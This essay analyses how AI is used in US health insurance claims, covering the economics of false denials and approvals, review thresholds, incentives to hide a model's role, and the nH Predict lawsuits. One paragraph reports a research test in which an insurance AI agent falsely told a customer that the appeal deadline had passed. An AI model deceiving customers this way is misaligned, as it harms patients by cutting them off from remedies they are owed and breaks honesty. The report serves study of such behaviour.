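# Liability for wrongful denials and wrongful approvals, and the oversight of AI in insurance claims

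## How insurers decide claims, and who pays for each kind of error

A health insurance claim is a request for an insurer to pay for medical care. Insurers in the United States decide millions of claims a year and use software for much of the sorting. An insurer makes a false denial when it refuses a claim that the policy or the law requires it to cover, and a false approval when it pays or authorises a claim that neither requires it to cover. A false denial can leave a patient untreated or in debt, while the money spent on a false approval ultimately comes from premiums, employers or taxes. The law also penalises the two errors differently, so an insurer may have more reason to avoid one than the other. That can affect how it tunes its software, how carefully its staff check the software's recommendations, and how openly it describes the software's part in a refusal.

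### One claim, from request to court

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has had surgery for a broken hip, and the hospital doctor wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists look after people who are not yet fit to go home. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. The government pays the plan a fixed sum per member.

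Before she moves, the hospital must request prior authorization. Without this approval from the insurer, the plan will not cover the stay. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members were in plans that required it for skilled nursing, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. The hospital sends her records, and the plan can approve the request, ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor wanted, or refuse.

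Insurers refuse some requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form or a facility outside the plan's network. They refuse others for lack of medical necessity, meaning that the request does not meet the plan's clinical criteria. Most of the dispute over AI concerns medical necessity refusals, because they require judgement about a particular patient. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the median response time for a standard request was about a day in 2025. The large insurers in that analysis denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care (private plans that states pay to cover people on low incomes), and 18% on the Marketplace, where people buy their own policies under the Affordable Care Act.

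Suppose the plan approves two weeks. During her stay, it reviews whether coverage should continue (a continued-stay review) and may decide that she can now manage at home. After she leaves, the facility sends its bill and the plan begins payment review. It compares the days billed with the days it authorised, looks for duplicates, and decides how much to pay.

She or the facility can contest a refusal at any of these points, first through an internal appeal to the plan. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no automatic review, though anyone with private coverage can ask for an external one. Court is the last step, and few people reach it because patients rarely appeal, even though insurers reverse a large share of contested denials.

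### Where the software sits

The oldest tool is the rules engine, a chain of if-then statements such as "if the patient has this diagnosis and that test result, approve the scan." MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, found that states and Medicaid plans still used rules engines more than any other kind of automation. Predictive models use past cases to estimate, for example, how many days a patient with a given injury and age will need in a nursing facility. A plan can use that estimate when deciding how many days to approve and, later, whether the stay should end. Fraud scores are also predictions. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo for state insurance regulators, lists phantom billing (charging for services nobody delivered)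 and upcoding (billing a visit as a more expensive one) among their targets.

Language models are the newest tools in claims review and are mostly used for reading. Insurers describe using them to extract facts from scanned records, check whether files are complete, and summarise clinical notes for human reviewers. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can give the reviewer a preconceived answer. A tool with no power to deny claims may therefore still have considerable model influence, which is the effect of a model's output on a decision, whoever formally makes it. They also warn that tools that learn from an insurer's past decisions treat old denials as correct and so repeat the mistakes in them.

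The best adoption figures come from a survey by 16 states, with answers due in January 2025, so they are nearly two years old. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the association of state insurance regulators, reports that 78 of 93 health insurers (84%) used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. The survey left out fixed-rule algorithms, so automation as a whole was more common. Forty-two insurers had AI in production for fraud detection, 31 for deciding claims and only 18 for prior authorization. Mello and colleagues put the prior authorization figure at 37%, which matches the count from the same survey if the 16 insurers that expected to start within a year are included.

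Among the 76 insurers that sell individual policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and 29 had it in production. Only 9 (12%) were doing so for denial, with 4 in production. The 29 is hard to reconcile with the 18 in the survey's overall count, so it seems best to treat all these figures as rough. Still, the gap between approval and denial is too wide to be the result of counting errors, and it fits what states and plans told MACPAC. They said their tools either approve a request or pass it to a clinician, and humans make the denials. One state, however, let its system deny requests automatically for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form.

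These accounts come from the insurers and agencies themselves. Even in the process they describe, software could strongly influence decisions, because a clinician who sees only the requests a program did not approve already knows the program's result. As of June 2026, MACPAC reported, no study had compared rates of wrongful denial with and without automation.

In the regulators' surveys, most insurers of all four types used AI, planned to, or planned to explore it: 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. The car and home surveys defined AI more narrowly.

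### Who bears the cost

The plan makes a false denial if it refuses the woman's nursing stay although she meets Medicare's conditions for it. Paying a facility for therapy sessions that never took place is a false approval, and so is paying an honest bill for a stay that Medicare's rules do not cover because the patient could safely have gone home.

Patients bear most of the harm from a wrongful denial. In a KFF survey that Carroll (2025) cited in a presentation to state insurance legislators, 26% of people with denied claims had significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, 24% saw their health decline and 55% paid more than they expected. Those figures cover rightful denials as well as wrongful ones, so they don't measure how often insurers make mistakes. Providers also lose, because a patient waiting for an answer about post-acute care, the care that follows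 a hospital stay, usually waits in a hospital bed, as Healthcare Dive noted in its June 2026 coverage of federal reports on Medicare Advantage. The hospital cannot give that bed to anyone else, and the patient may face bills for the extra days. By the reasoning in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), taxpayers lose too, because the government has already paid the plan to provide the care.

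Whoever pays the claim bears the initial cost of a false approval. Insurers then pass higher claims costs on to other policyholders and employers through premiums. Family coverage through an employer cost an average of $28,303 a year, of which workers paid $7,471, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). In public programmes, taxpayers bear the loss. Patients may also pay part of the bill for care that did not help them, and unnecessary treatment can harm them.

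Insurers can also see false approvals more easily than false denials. The money spent on a false approval appears in their accounts, even if nobody recognises the mistake, but a false denial looks like a saving unless somebody complains.

### Whose money the decision-maker is spending

An insurer denies a claim when the estimated probability that it owes the claim is below its denial threshold. If false approvals cost the insurer more than false denials do, it has an incentive to set that threshold high. The strength of the incentive depends on who keeps the money when a claim is denied.

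In a fully insured plan, the insurer collects premiums and takes the risk, so it keeps what it does not spend. The Affordable Care Act limits how much it can keep by setting a minimum medical loss ratio, which is the share of premiums spent on medical claims and on improving the quality of care. The minimum is 80% for individual and small-group policies and 85% for large groups. An insurer below the minimum must return the difference to its customers as a rebate. The rebate depends on the insurer's average over three years (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, 2026).

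The floor removes the gain from further denials only for insurers that are already at or below it. For example, an insurer with $100 million in individual premiums that spends $84 million on care can deny another $1 million of claims, stay above the 80% floor, and keep the whole million. If it was spending exactly $80 million, the same denials would lower its ratio to 79%, and it would owe a $1 million rebate and gain nothing. These figures leave out the averaging and some adjustments for taxes.

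Most of the market seems to be above the floor. In 2025 insurers spent an average of 93% of premiums on claims in the individual market, 87% in small groups and 91% in large groups, by a simpler measure that McGough and colleagues use. An insurer at 93% has seven cents of each premium dollar left for administration and profit, and the rule does not stop it from seeking savings in claims. Some insurers fall short, and McGough and colleagues expected rebates of about $759 million in 2026. These insurers may instead have a reason to pay doubtful claims, since they lose little by spending money they would otherwise have to give back. *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017) used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment and found that claims costs rose nearly one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the floor, by 7% in the individual market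 and 2% in the group market, while premiums did not change.

A Medicare Advantage plan gets the same fixed payment whether or not it approves a nursing facility stay for a member with a broken hip. In 2023 the average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in a nursing facility, $24,000 in an inpatient rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, so a single refusal can save a lot. Plans must spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement, but they keep the savings as long as they stay above that floor. The inspector general found higher denial rates for the two more expensive settings, and differences between for-profit and nonprofit plans. The investigators took this as a sign that money may be part of the explanation, though they could not tell from their data which denials were wrong. Plans also have some financial reason to approve rehabilitation,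 because if they refuse it and the patient falls at home, they pay for the readmission, provided she is still a member.

Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. KFF put the share at 71% in 2026, and at 85% in larger firms. In these plans, the employer pays claims out of its own assets and usually hires an administrator, often an insurance company, to run the plan (Center Forward, 2025). The loss-ratio floor does not apply to them. An administrator on a flat fee gains nothing directly from a denial and loses nothing from a false approval, which might make it careless about both kinds of error. But it wants to keep the contract, and employers watch costs: 10% of large firms told KFF that they had responded to rising costs by adding requirements such as prior authorization. If the contract gives the administrator a share of savings, its incentive moves closer to an insurer's.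 Employers also have to deal with workers whose care the plan delays, and in October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to reform prior authorization in their own self-funded plans, according to *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026).

### The case for review

Insurers defend claims review as a check on waste. Estimates of wasteful spending in American health care run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, according to MACPAC, which also cites studies in which prior authorization cut costs without lowering the quality of care, and others that raise concerns about harm to patients. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, answered the inspector general by pointing to wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care, and said that many denials come from paperwork errors. Providers also have a financial interest,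 because they earn more when insurers approve more. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that providers' AI record-keeping tools can help them choose billing codes that pay higher rates.

This is a good argument for having some review, but a weaker one for any particular amount. The waste estimates cover the whole health system, including much waste that no claims reviewer could catch. A false denial also holds down spending just as a correct one does, so lower premiums cannot show that an insurer is denying the right claims.

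### What the law makes each side pay

The basic remedy for a false denial is payment of the benefit owed. In many states, a policyholder can also sue for bad faith, an insurer's unreasonable handling of a claim, and win damages beyond that amount. Most people with employer coverage cannot, because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law that governs most employer health plans, preempts, or overrides, state bad-faith claims. ERISA limits what members can recover in court, broadly to the benefit itself and sometimes legal fees.

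Regulators can also impose fines or bring their own cases. The US Department of Labor, for instance, accused a large administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing medical necessity individually. The administrator settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement set up a fund to compensate members.

Insurers mainly remedy a false approval by recovering the overpayment, often by deducting it from the provider's later bills. This works better for phantom billing than for a stay the insurer itself authorised, but in both cases the loss is financial and repayment makes up for it. After a wrongful denial, a court can order a plan to pay for a nursing stay a year late, but by then the weeks when rehabilitation would have helped the patient most have passed.

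## How unequal error costs set the point at which a claim is denied or reviewed

Decision theory uses the unequal costs of false denials and false approvals to derive a rule for when to deny a claim, and the result depends almost entirely on whose costs are counted.

### The denial threshold

Let p be the probability that the insurer owes a claim, A the cost of a false approval and D the cost of a false denial, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Approval is an error with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. The expected cost of denial is pD. Denial is therefore cheaper when pD is less than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

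p < A/(A + D).

The fraction on the right is the denial threshold. Suppose a false approval of a $10,000 claim wastes the whole sum, while a false denial does $40,000 of harm to the patient and others. The threshold is then 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. The insurer should pay any claim that has at least a 20% chance of being valid, even though most claims just above the threshold are invalid. At p = 0.3, for instance, denial costs $12,000 on average and approval costs $7,000.

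*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule for machine-learning systems. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of $1 and $4 give the same threshold as $10,000 and $40,000. Training for the highest accuracy, as standard methods do, amounts to using a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when the two errors cost the same.

Ignoring unequal error costs can be expensive. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies liability cover for the makers of AI systems, using breast cancer screening as its example. A missed cancer that leads to litigation costs close to $1 million on average, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. Choosing the threshold for accuracy, rather than to limit the average loss in the worst outcomes, made that loss 77% higher in screening and 297% higher in diagnostic use.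 In this example the AI's maker pays for missed cancers, so it has a financial reason to set the threshold in the patient's favour, whereas a health insurer can have a financial reason to do the opposite.

### The same claim in the insurer's accounts

Suppose a plan denies a $10,000 claim that it knows it owes. Assume that the patient appeals 18% of the time and wins 95% of those appeals, the rates that HHS OIG found for nursing facility requests in June 2024. The plan then pays 17.1% of the claims it denies, an average of $1,710 per denial. If each appeal costs $500 to handle, that adds $90. The expected cost of a denial is therefore $1,800, which is $8,200 less than paying the claim.

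No threshold makes sense with these numbers. Elkan's rule requires a wrong answer to cost more than the right one. When this holds for only one kind of case, the cheapest policy is to give every case the same answer, which here is denial. The two calculations differ because the first counted paying a valid claim as costing nothing. That is reasonable from society's point of view, since the money buys care the patient is entitled to, but the insurer still has to spend it.

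A plan might also be liable for an average of X dollars for every false denial, whether or not the patient appeals. If appeals succeed as often against correct denials as against false ones, denying a claim then costs $1,800 + pX, where p is the probability that the plan owes the claim. Approving it costs $10,000, so the plan denies when p is below 8,200/X. If X is $8,200, that threshold is 1, so the plan no longer gains by denying a claim it certainly owes, but it still denies any claim that is less than certain. Getting it to approve doubtful claims takes a much larger liability. The threshold falls to 0.5 when X is $16,400 and to 0.2 when X is $41,000.

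Real plans approve most requests, so this arithmetic leaves out something important. Its weakest assumption is probably that patients appeal right and wrong denials at the same 18% rate, since those with good claims may be more likely to appeal. If half the denials were wrong and all the successful appeals came from that half, the plan would reverse 34% of its false denials and save about $6,400 on each rather than $8,200. In the extreme case, only 17.1% of denials were wrong and patients contested every one successfully. Each false denial would then cost the plan $10,500, more than paying the claim at once. The audit figures alone cannot rule this out, though it would require sick people and their doctors to contest nearly every wrong denial.

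The example also assumes that the plan pays nothing more after a denial, although it may have to pay for visiting nurses or a readmission. If this care averages $3,000 per denial, the plan's saving drops to $5,200. For some patients, this care will cost more than the care requested, so approving the request would save the plan money.

Damage to an insurer's reputation adds to the cost of wrongful denials, as liability does. Members may leave, hospitals may refuse to sign contracts, and an employer may replace its administrator after enough complaints. These losses could add up to $8,200 per false denial if people could see which insurers refuse valid claims, but patients choosing a plan rarely can. Losing a member can also save the plan money, since someone who leaves over a refused nursing stay may need care that costs more than the plan receives for her.

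Denials may also deter later requests, because a doctor who has lost several arguments with a plan might stop asking. Suppose one denial in ten leads a doctor to drop another $10,000 request that the plan would owe. Each denial then saves the plan a further $1,000 on average, and the liability needed to cancel its gain rises to $9,200. This part of the saving carries almost no legal risk, because there is no refusal to appeal when a request is never made. Some of the dropped requests would have been for care the plan did not owe, and deterring those is useful.

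Insurers can influence the appeal rate because they write the denial letters and answer the telephones, and increasingly they can use AI agents for both. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reproduces a test conversation in which an insurance agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 falsely told a customer that the time limit for appealing against a refused MRI scan had passed. One staged conversation, from a condition labelled "instructed", cannot show how often this happens to real customers. But in the worked example, each percentage point off the appeal rate saves the plan $100 per false denial, so the incentive to discourage appeals is not small.

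### Damages multipliers

If the only remedy is the benefit, the insurer pays $10,000 in 17.1% of cases and nothing in the rest. To make it pay $10,000 on average, courts would have to apply a damages multiplier of 1/0.171, awarding about 5.8 times the benefit each time a patient won. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued on this ground that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under ERISA, however, a member of an employer plan can usually recover little more than the benefit, which is a multiplier of about one.

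The 5.8 figure is sensitive to the appeal data. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* cites an earlier federal finding that enrollees appealed only 1% of denials between 2014 and 2016, and that plans overturned 75% of the denials appealed. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives an overturn rate of 36% for long-term care hospitals. The table applies each rate to the same $10,000 claim, with a cost of $500 per appeal.

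| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Plan's expected cost after denial | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | $1,800 | 5.8 |
| The same, with half as many appeals | 9% | 95% | $900 | 11.7 |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 18% (assumed) | 36% | $738 | 15.4 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2014–2016 | 1% | 75% | $80 | 133 |

The multiplier for long-term hospitals is probably too high. A multiplier should offset only the wrongful denials that are never overturned, and a low overturn rate may mean that more of the denials were correct.

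Multiplying the benefit also leaves out the harm to the patient. It removes the plan's gain from denying claims it clearly owes, as the $8,200 did above, and leaves the denial threshold at about 1. Multiplying the $40,000 of harm gives each patient who wins about $234,000 on top of the benefit. That averages to a liability of $40,000 per false denial and lowers the threshold to about 0.2. Few legislatures would write such a figure into a statute, and there is a reasonable argument that they shouldn't.

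*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) made that argument with an example about toxic waste. A firm has a 1% risk of a leak that would do $6 million of damage, and a precaution would reduce the damage to $5 million, so the precaution is worth $10,000 to society. If a leaking firm has only a 25% chance of having to pay, the precaution saves the firm $2,500, and a multiplier of four restores the full $10,000. This textbook case assumes that the precaution doesn't affect the chance of being held liable. If courts and regulators instead go easier on careful firms, so that the precaution lowers that chance from 25% to 10%, the firm's expected liability drops from $15,000 to $5,000. The firm then gains the full $10,000 without a multiplier. A fixed multiplier of four would raise its gain to $40,000, four times what the precaution is worth.

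Claims handling looks more like this revised case than the textbook one. A plan that has a doctor read the file before each refusal should make fewer false denials, and the remaining ones will be easier to defend in court. The right fixed multiplier is therefore smaller than the one the appeal rate implies, but how much smaller depends on how fast the chance of liability falls as care improves.

Setting the penalty too high also harms people. If the average liability were $80,000 rather than $40,000, the denial threshold would fall to about 0.1, and the plan would start paying claims with a 15% chance of being valid. For every hundred such claims, it would waste $850,000 to avoid $600,000 of harm, and premiums would rise to cover the $850,000. Anyone who dropped their cover as a result would have no insurance to claim on.

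Craswell also explains that where firms can be sure of avoiding liability by meeting a clear standard, the penalty for breaching it can be very large without causing over-deterrence, because a firm that complies never pays it. But medical necessity is not a clear standard. Courts and reviewers disagree about it, so even a careful insurer runs some risk of liability, and every increase in the penalty gives it another reason to pay doubtful claims. Insurers can more easily be certain they are following rules about procedure, such as who must read a file, but following those rules doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

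An average liability of $8,200 per false denial could come from a single $82 million verdict for every 10,000 false denials, with no other payouts. An insurer that fears ruinous losses would respond to the risk of that verdict more strongly than the average suggests, while one that expects such verdicts to hit only its competitors might ignore it. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's threshold has the same form as the simple one but gives more weight to costs in the worst scenarios. They found that greater risk aversion can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which kind of error dominates those scenarios.

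### When human review pays

An insurer need not choose between accepting a model's recommendation and rejecting it. It can pay someone to look. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derived a rule for doing so in software that reads invoices and bank statements, and it transfers to claims. Let q be the model's confidence that its answer is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that an error remains afterwards. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is cheaper when

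q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose reviewers get 5% of cases wrong and each review costs $50. If an error costs the insurer $1,000, it should review any recommendation in which the model is less than 90% confident. If an error costs $100, the cut-off falls to 45%, and the insurer would review nothing, because a model that recommends the likelier of two answers is always at least 50% confident. If the loss is instead the $40,000 of harm from a false denial, the cut-off rises to almost 95%. It stays below 100% almost entirely because reviewers also make errors.

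If a recommended denial is wrong, the insurer's loss from the error is its expected liability minus the $8,200 it saves by not paying the claim. The loss is $1,000 if the expected liability is $9,200 but only $100 if it is $8,300, so a fairly small change in the law could decide whether anyone reads the file. If the expected liability is below $8,200, the insurer gains from the error, and a reviewer who catches it costs the insurer money on top of the $50 fee. That added cost is $3,200 if the expected liability is $5,000, and $8,200 if there is no liability.

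A plan can have a financial reason to use nominal review, meaning human sign-off too brief or constrained to change the outcome. It might pay for sign-off because the law requires it or because a doctor's signature makes a denial easier to defend. It gets both benefits even if the doctor never disagrees with the software. States and plans told MACPAC that humans make their denials, but human involvement alone doesn't show that the review can change the outcome.

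Lonkar's formula uses one loss for every error. Research on deferral, which studies when a model should hand a case to a person, allows different losses for the two errors. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such a rule on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction should go to the expert if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "warm" prediction only if that chance exceeds 33%. By the same reasoning, a claims system needs one review threshold for recommended denials and another for recommended approvals. With the costs of $40,000 and $10,000 from the opening example and a flawless $50 reviewer, the thresholds are 0.125% and 0.5%, which would send almost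 every claim to a person.

Insurers have limited staff to review claims. Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, they should take those with the largest expected saving, so each additional review is expected to save less than the one before. Lonkar treats review capacity as a hard limit, alongside maximum rates for the most serious errors. If no cut-off satisfies both, the system is not fit to run automatically. Its owner should not loosen the error limits after seeing the results, though an insurer under pressure to clear a backlog would be tempted to.

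Reviewers also have to be more accurate than the model on the cases it sends them, which tend to be the hard ones. In the river test, Yu and colleagues calculated that reviewers would raise overall accuracy only if they were right more than 93% of the time. In simulations, the break-even accuracy was between 90% and 95%, as predicted.

### Scores that do not mean what they appear to mean

Every formula so far assumes that the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that one in five claims scored 0.2 is owed. Many models rank cases well but get the probabilities wrong. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the threshold by experiment instead of taking it from the formula.

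A model can also be calibrated for the wrong population. Suppose a developer trains a claims model on claims of which half are valid, and an insurer then uses it where 90% are. If nothing else differs between the two populations, Elkan's correction converts a score of 0.2 to a 0.69 probability that the claim is valid. The insurer would refuse the claim at a threshold that looks generous to patients, and more than two-thirds of refusals at that score would be wrong.

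More sophisticated estimates of error do not necessarily lower costs. Yu and colleagues trained a second model on six groups of signals to predict when the river model would fail. It ranked errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, but using it cost 0.567 per day, against 0.416 under the simple confidence rule, where a review costs 1. It sent 44% of days to the expert, against 31% under the simple rule. Because a missed warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, the decision depended on distinguishing risks slightly below 1% from risks slightly above it, and the second model had only about 100 past errors to learn from. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, a built-in check flagged every case as unfamiliar and sent it for review. Reviewing every case had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited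 in number.

Insurers face a worse version of this problem because, unlike a river's temperature, the correct decision on a claim may never become known. In the nursing facility figures, nobody appealed 82% of the denials, so the insurer never learned which of those were mistakes. Mello and colleagues warned that a model trained on the insurer's records will count them all as correct. Its predictions could then be perfectly calibrated to the insurer's usual decisions but badly wrong about what the insurer owes.

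### When it pays to hide the model's part

An insurer can reduce its expected liability by denying fewer valid claims or by making its denials harder to trace to a model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an insurer pays a penalty of 100 when a court or regulator holds it liable for a model-driven false denial. Suppose also that the chance of liability is 0.5 if the insurer discloses the model's role and 0.05 if it hides that role, for instance by having a doctor sign the letter. The expected penalty is then 50 with disclosure and 5 with concealment.

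If the insurer also pays an extra penalty S when it is caught concealing the model's part, the expected cost of concealment is 0.05 × (100 + S). This reaches 50, the expected cost of disclosure, only when S is 900, nine times the penalty for the false denial itself. In general, concealment is cheaper than disclosure unless S is at least F × (d/h − 1), where F is the penalty for the false denial, d is the chance of liability after disclosure, and h is the chance after concealment.

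Damages multipliers make it harder to keep insurers candid. Under the formula, multiplying F by 5.8 to make up for patients who never appeal also raises the S needed for candor from 900 to 5,220. The detection avoidance principle, as Sanchirico (2006) calls it in *Detection Avoidance*, is that a sanction discourages the violation but encourages those who still commit it to spend more on not getting caught. For the same reason, Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best.

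One response, which Stanley (1995) argued for, is to increase sanctions with the amount of concealment, provided that authorities can measure it cheaply. Raskolnikov's *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* starts from a related weakness in tax law, where the penalties are the same whether a trick is easy or hard to find, so rational taxpayers choose the hard ones. An insurer that faces a flat penalty for all wrongful denials has a similar reason to prefer the process that leaves the least evidence.

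Sanchirico doubts that heavier penalties for concealment can deter it on their own, because they also give people a reason to hide the concealment. Someone who would be punished for destroying documents has a motive to destroy the evidence of having done so, and to lie about it. In one of Sanchirico's examples, the fine for every level of cover-up rises from $400,000 to $1 million. An offender can spend $1,000 on a second cover-up that cuts the chance of a fine for the first by two percentage points but raises the chance of a fine for the second by one point. The larger fine makes the second cover-up more attractive, because it adds $12,000 to the expected benefit and only $6,000 to the expected cost.

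Insurers may have reasons besides legal penalties to conceal their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators who post AI-generated content on platforms where audiences value it less once it is labelled as AI. In its illustrative case, the platform detects 60% of hidden AI use, and audiences value detected content a further 20% less than if the creator had disclosed it. If the AI content is as good as human work and there is no other penalty, a creator who uses AI does better by hiding it whenever the label would cut its value by more than about 23%. Patients, jurors and journalists may well think worse of a claim denial, too, if they learn that software recommended it. Creators in the paper can also choose not to use AI, as insurers can, so a penalty on disclosed use could lead an insurer to abandon a model that made better decisions than its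 staff.

Leniency for insurers that disclose would also narrow the gap, by lowering the cost of disclosure. If disclosure halved F to 50, the concealment penalty needed would fall from 900 to 400. But the expected cost of an openly made false denial would also halve, which would weaken the insurer's incentive to avoid making one.

Sanchirico prefers to design evidence gathering so that evidence is hard to hide, for example by exploiting the limits of memory and the tendency of agreements to keep quiet to break down. In claims handling, an automatic log could record the model's output, the time the reviewer spent on the file and the final decision, and an outside body could hold a copy. If this raised the chance of liability after concealment from 0.05 to 0.25, the extra penalty needed to make hiding evidence unprofitable would fall from 900 to 100.

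## UnitedHealth, Humana and the nH Predict lawsuits

Patients in two lawsuits argue that insurers let nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility, make denials that doctors were supposed to make. Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023, and members of Humana's plans filed *Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana* in Kentucky the next month. As of September 2026, neither court had decided whether the patients' account of the tool is true. The judges had decided which claims could go ahead and, in the UnitedHealth case, what evidence the company had to hand over.

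### What the tool predicts

naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. It began working for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. The price was roughly $2.5 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that naviHealth also served Humana and that the tool draws on records of about six million patients.

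nH Predict compares a new patient with similar past ones. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists its outputs for a patient in a skilled nursing facility. They are the expected length of stay, the physical function she may regain, the intensity of therapy, the help she will need after discharge, her risk of going back to hospital, and where similar patients went when they left. The model's data come only from nursing facility stays, and the company says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals.

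A denial threshold applies to the probability that the insurer owes the claim, and none of these outputs is that probability. Medicare covers a nursing facility stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can only get it as an inpatient there. A length-of-stay estimate shows how long similar people stayed. Some of them may have left early because an insurer stopped paying, and others may have stayed longer than they needed to.

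A plan could still turn the estimate into a rule for denials. Suppose the tool predicts 20 days for the woman with the broken hip, and half of similar patients stayed longer than that. If their stays matched their needs, ending coverage on day 20 would mean using a denial threshold of 0.5. With the error costs used earlier, $40,000 for a false denial and $10,000 for a false approval, the threshold should be 0.2, so the plan should keep paying until only a fifth of similar patients are still in the facility, perhaps on day 30. The lawsuits are about whether the insurers used the prediction as a limit at all.

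### The two accounts

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he was done, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that he was hospitalized in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July, that appeals were submitted on his behalf, and that the plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it denies any liability.

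The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement. In the Humana case, they also allege that the company refused to show patients the tool's reports, and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. The health news outlet STAT reported that, according to internal documents, naviHealth had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

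On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes more sense as a limit on averages than on individual stays. Suppose an employee looks after 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each. The predicted stays total 1,000 days, and the target allows 10 extra. If one patient needs two extra weeks, the others have to leave a combined four days early to keep the average within the target.

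UnitedHealth says nH Predict plays no part in denials. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. By its account, coordinators can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, who checks the patient's records against Medicare's criteria and, the company says, does not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the predictions to prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help choose the date of the next continued-stay review, although the coordinator makes the final decision on the date.

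The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023. That implies some earlier use, though the company says its medical directors never relied on it to deny a request. Humana takes much the same position in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), saying that physicians made each denial individually, based solely on Medicare's criteria, and that the allegations are "categorically false."

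These accounts conflict less than the lawyers make it seem. A doctor could decide every denial without opening an nH Predict report, while coordinators under pressure to meet a target referred more cases to that doctor on the predicted discharge date.

### How a review date can affect a denial

By UnitedHealth's own account, the tool has some influence on when a stay comes up for review, and a plan can only end coverage when it reviews the stay. Suppose doctors never see the tool's predictions and wrongly end coverage in 5% of reviews of patients who still need care, however often the reviews take place. A patient who needs six weeks and has a review every two weeks goes through two reviews before she is ready to leave, so her chance of a false denial is about 10%. With weekly reviews she goes through five, which raises the chance to about 23%.

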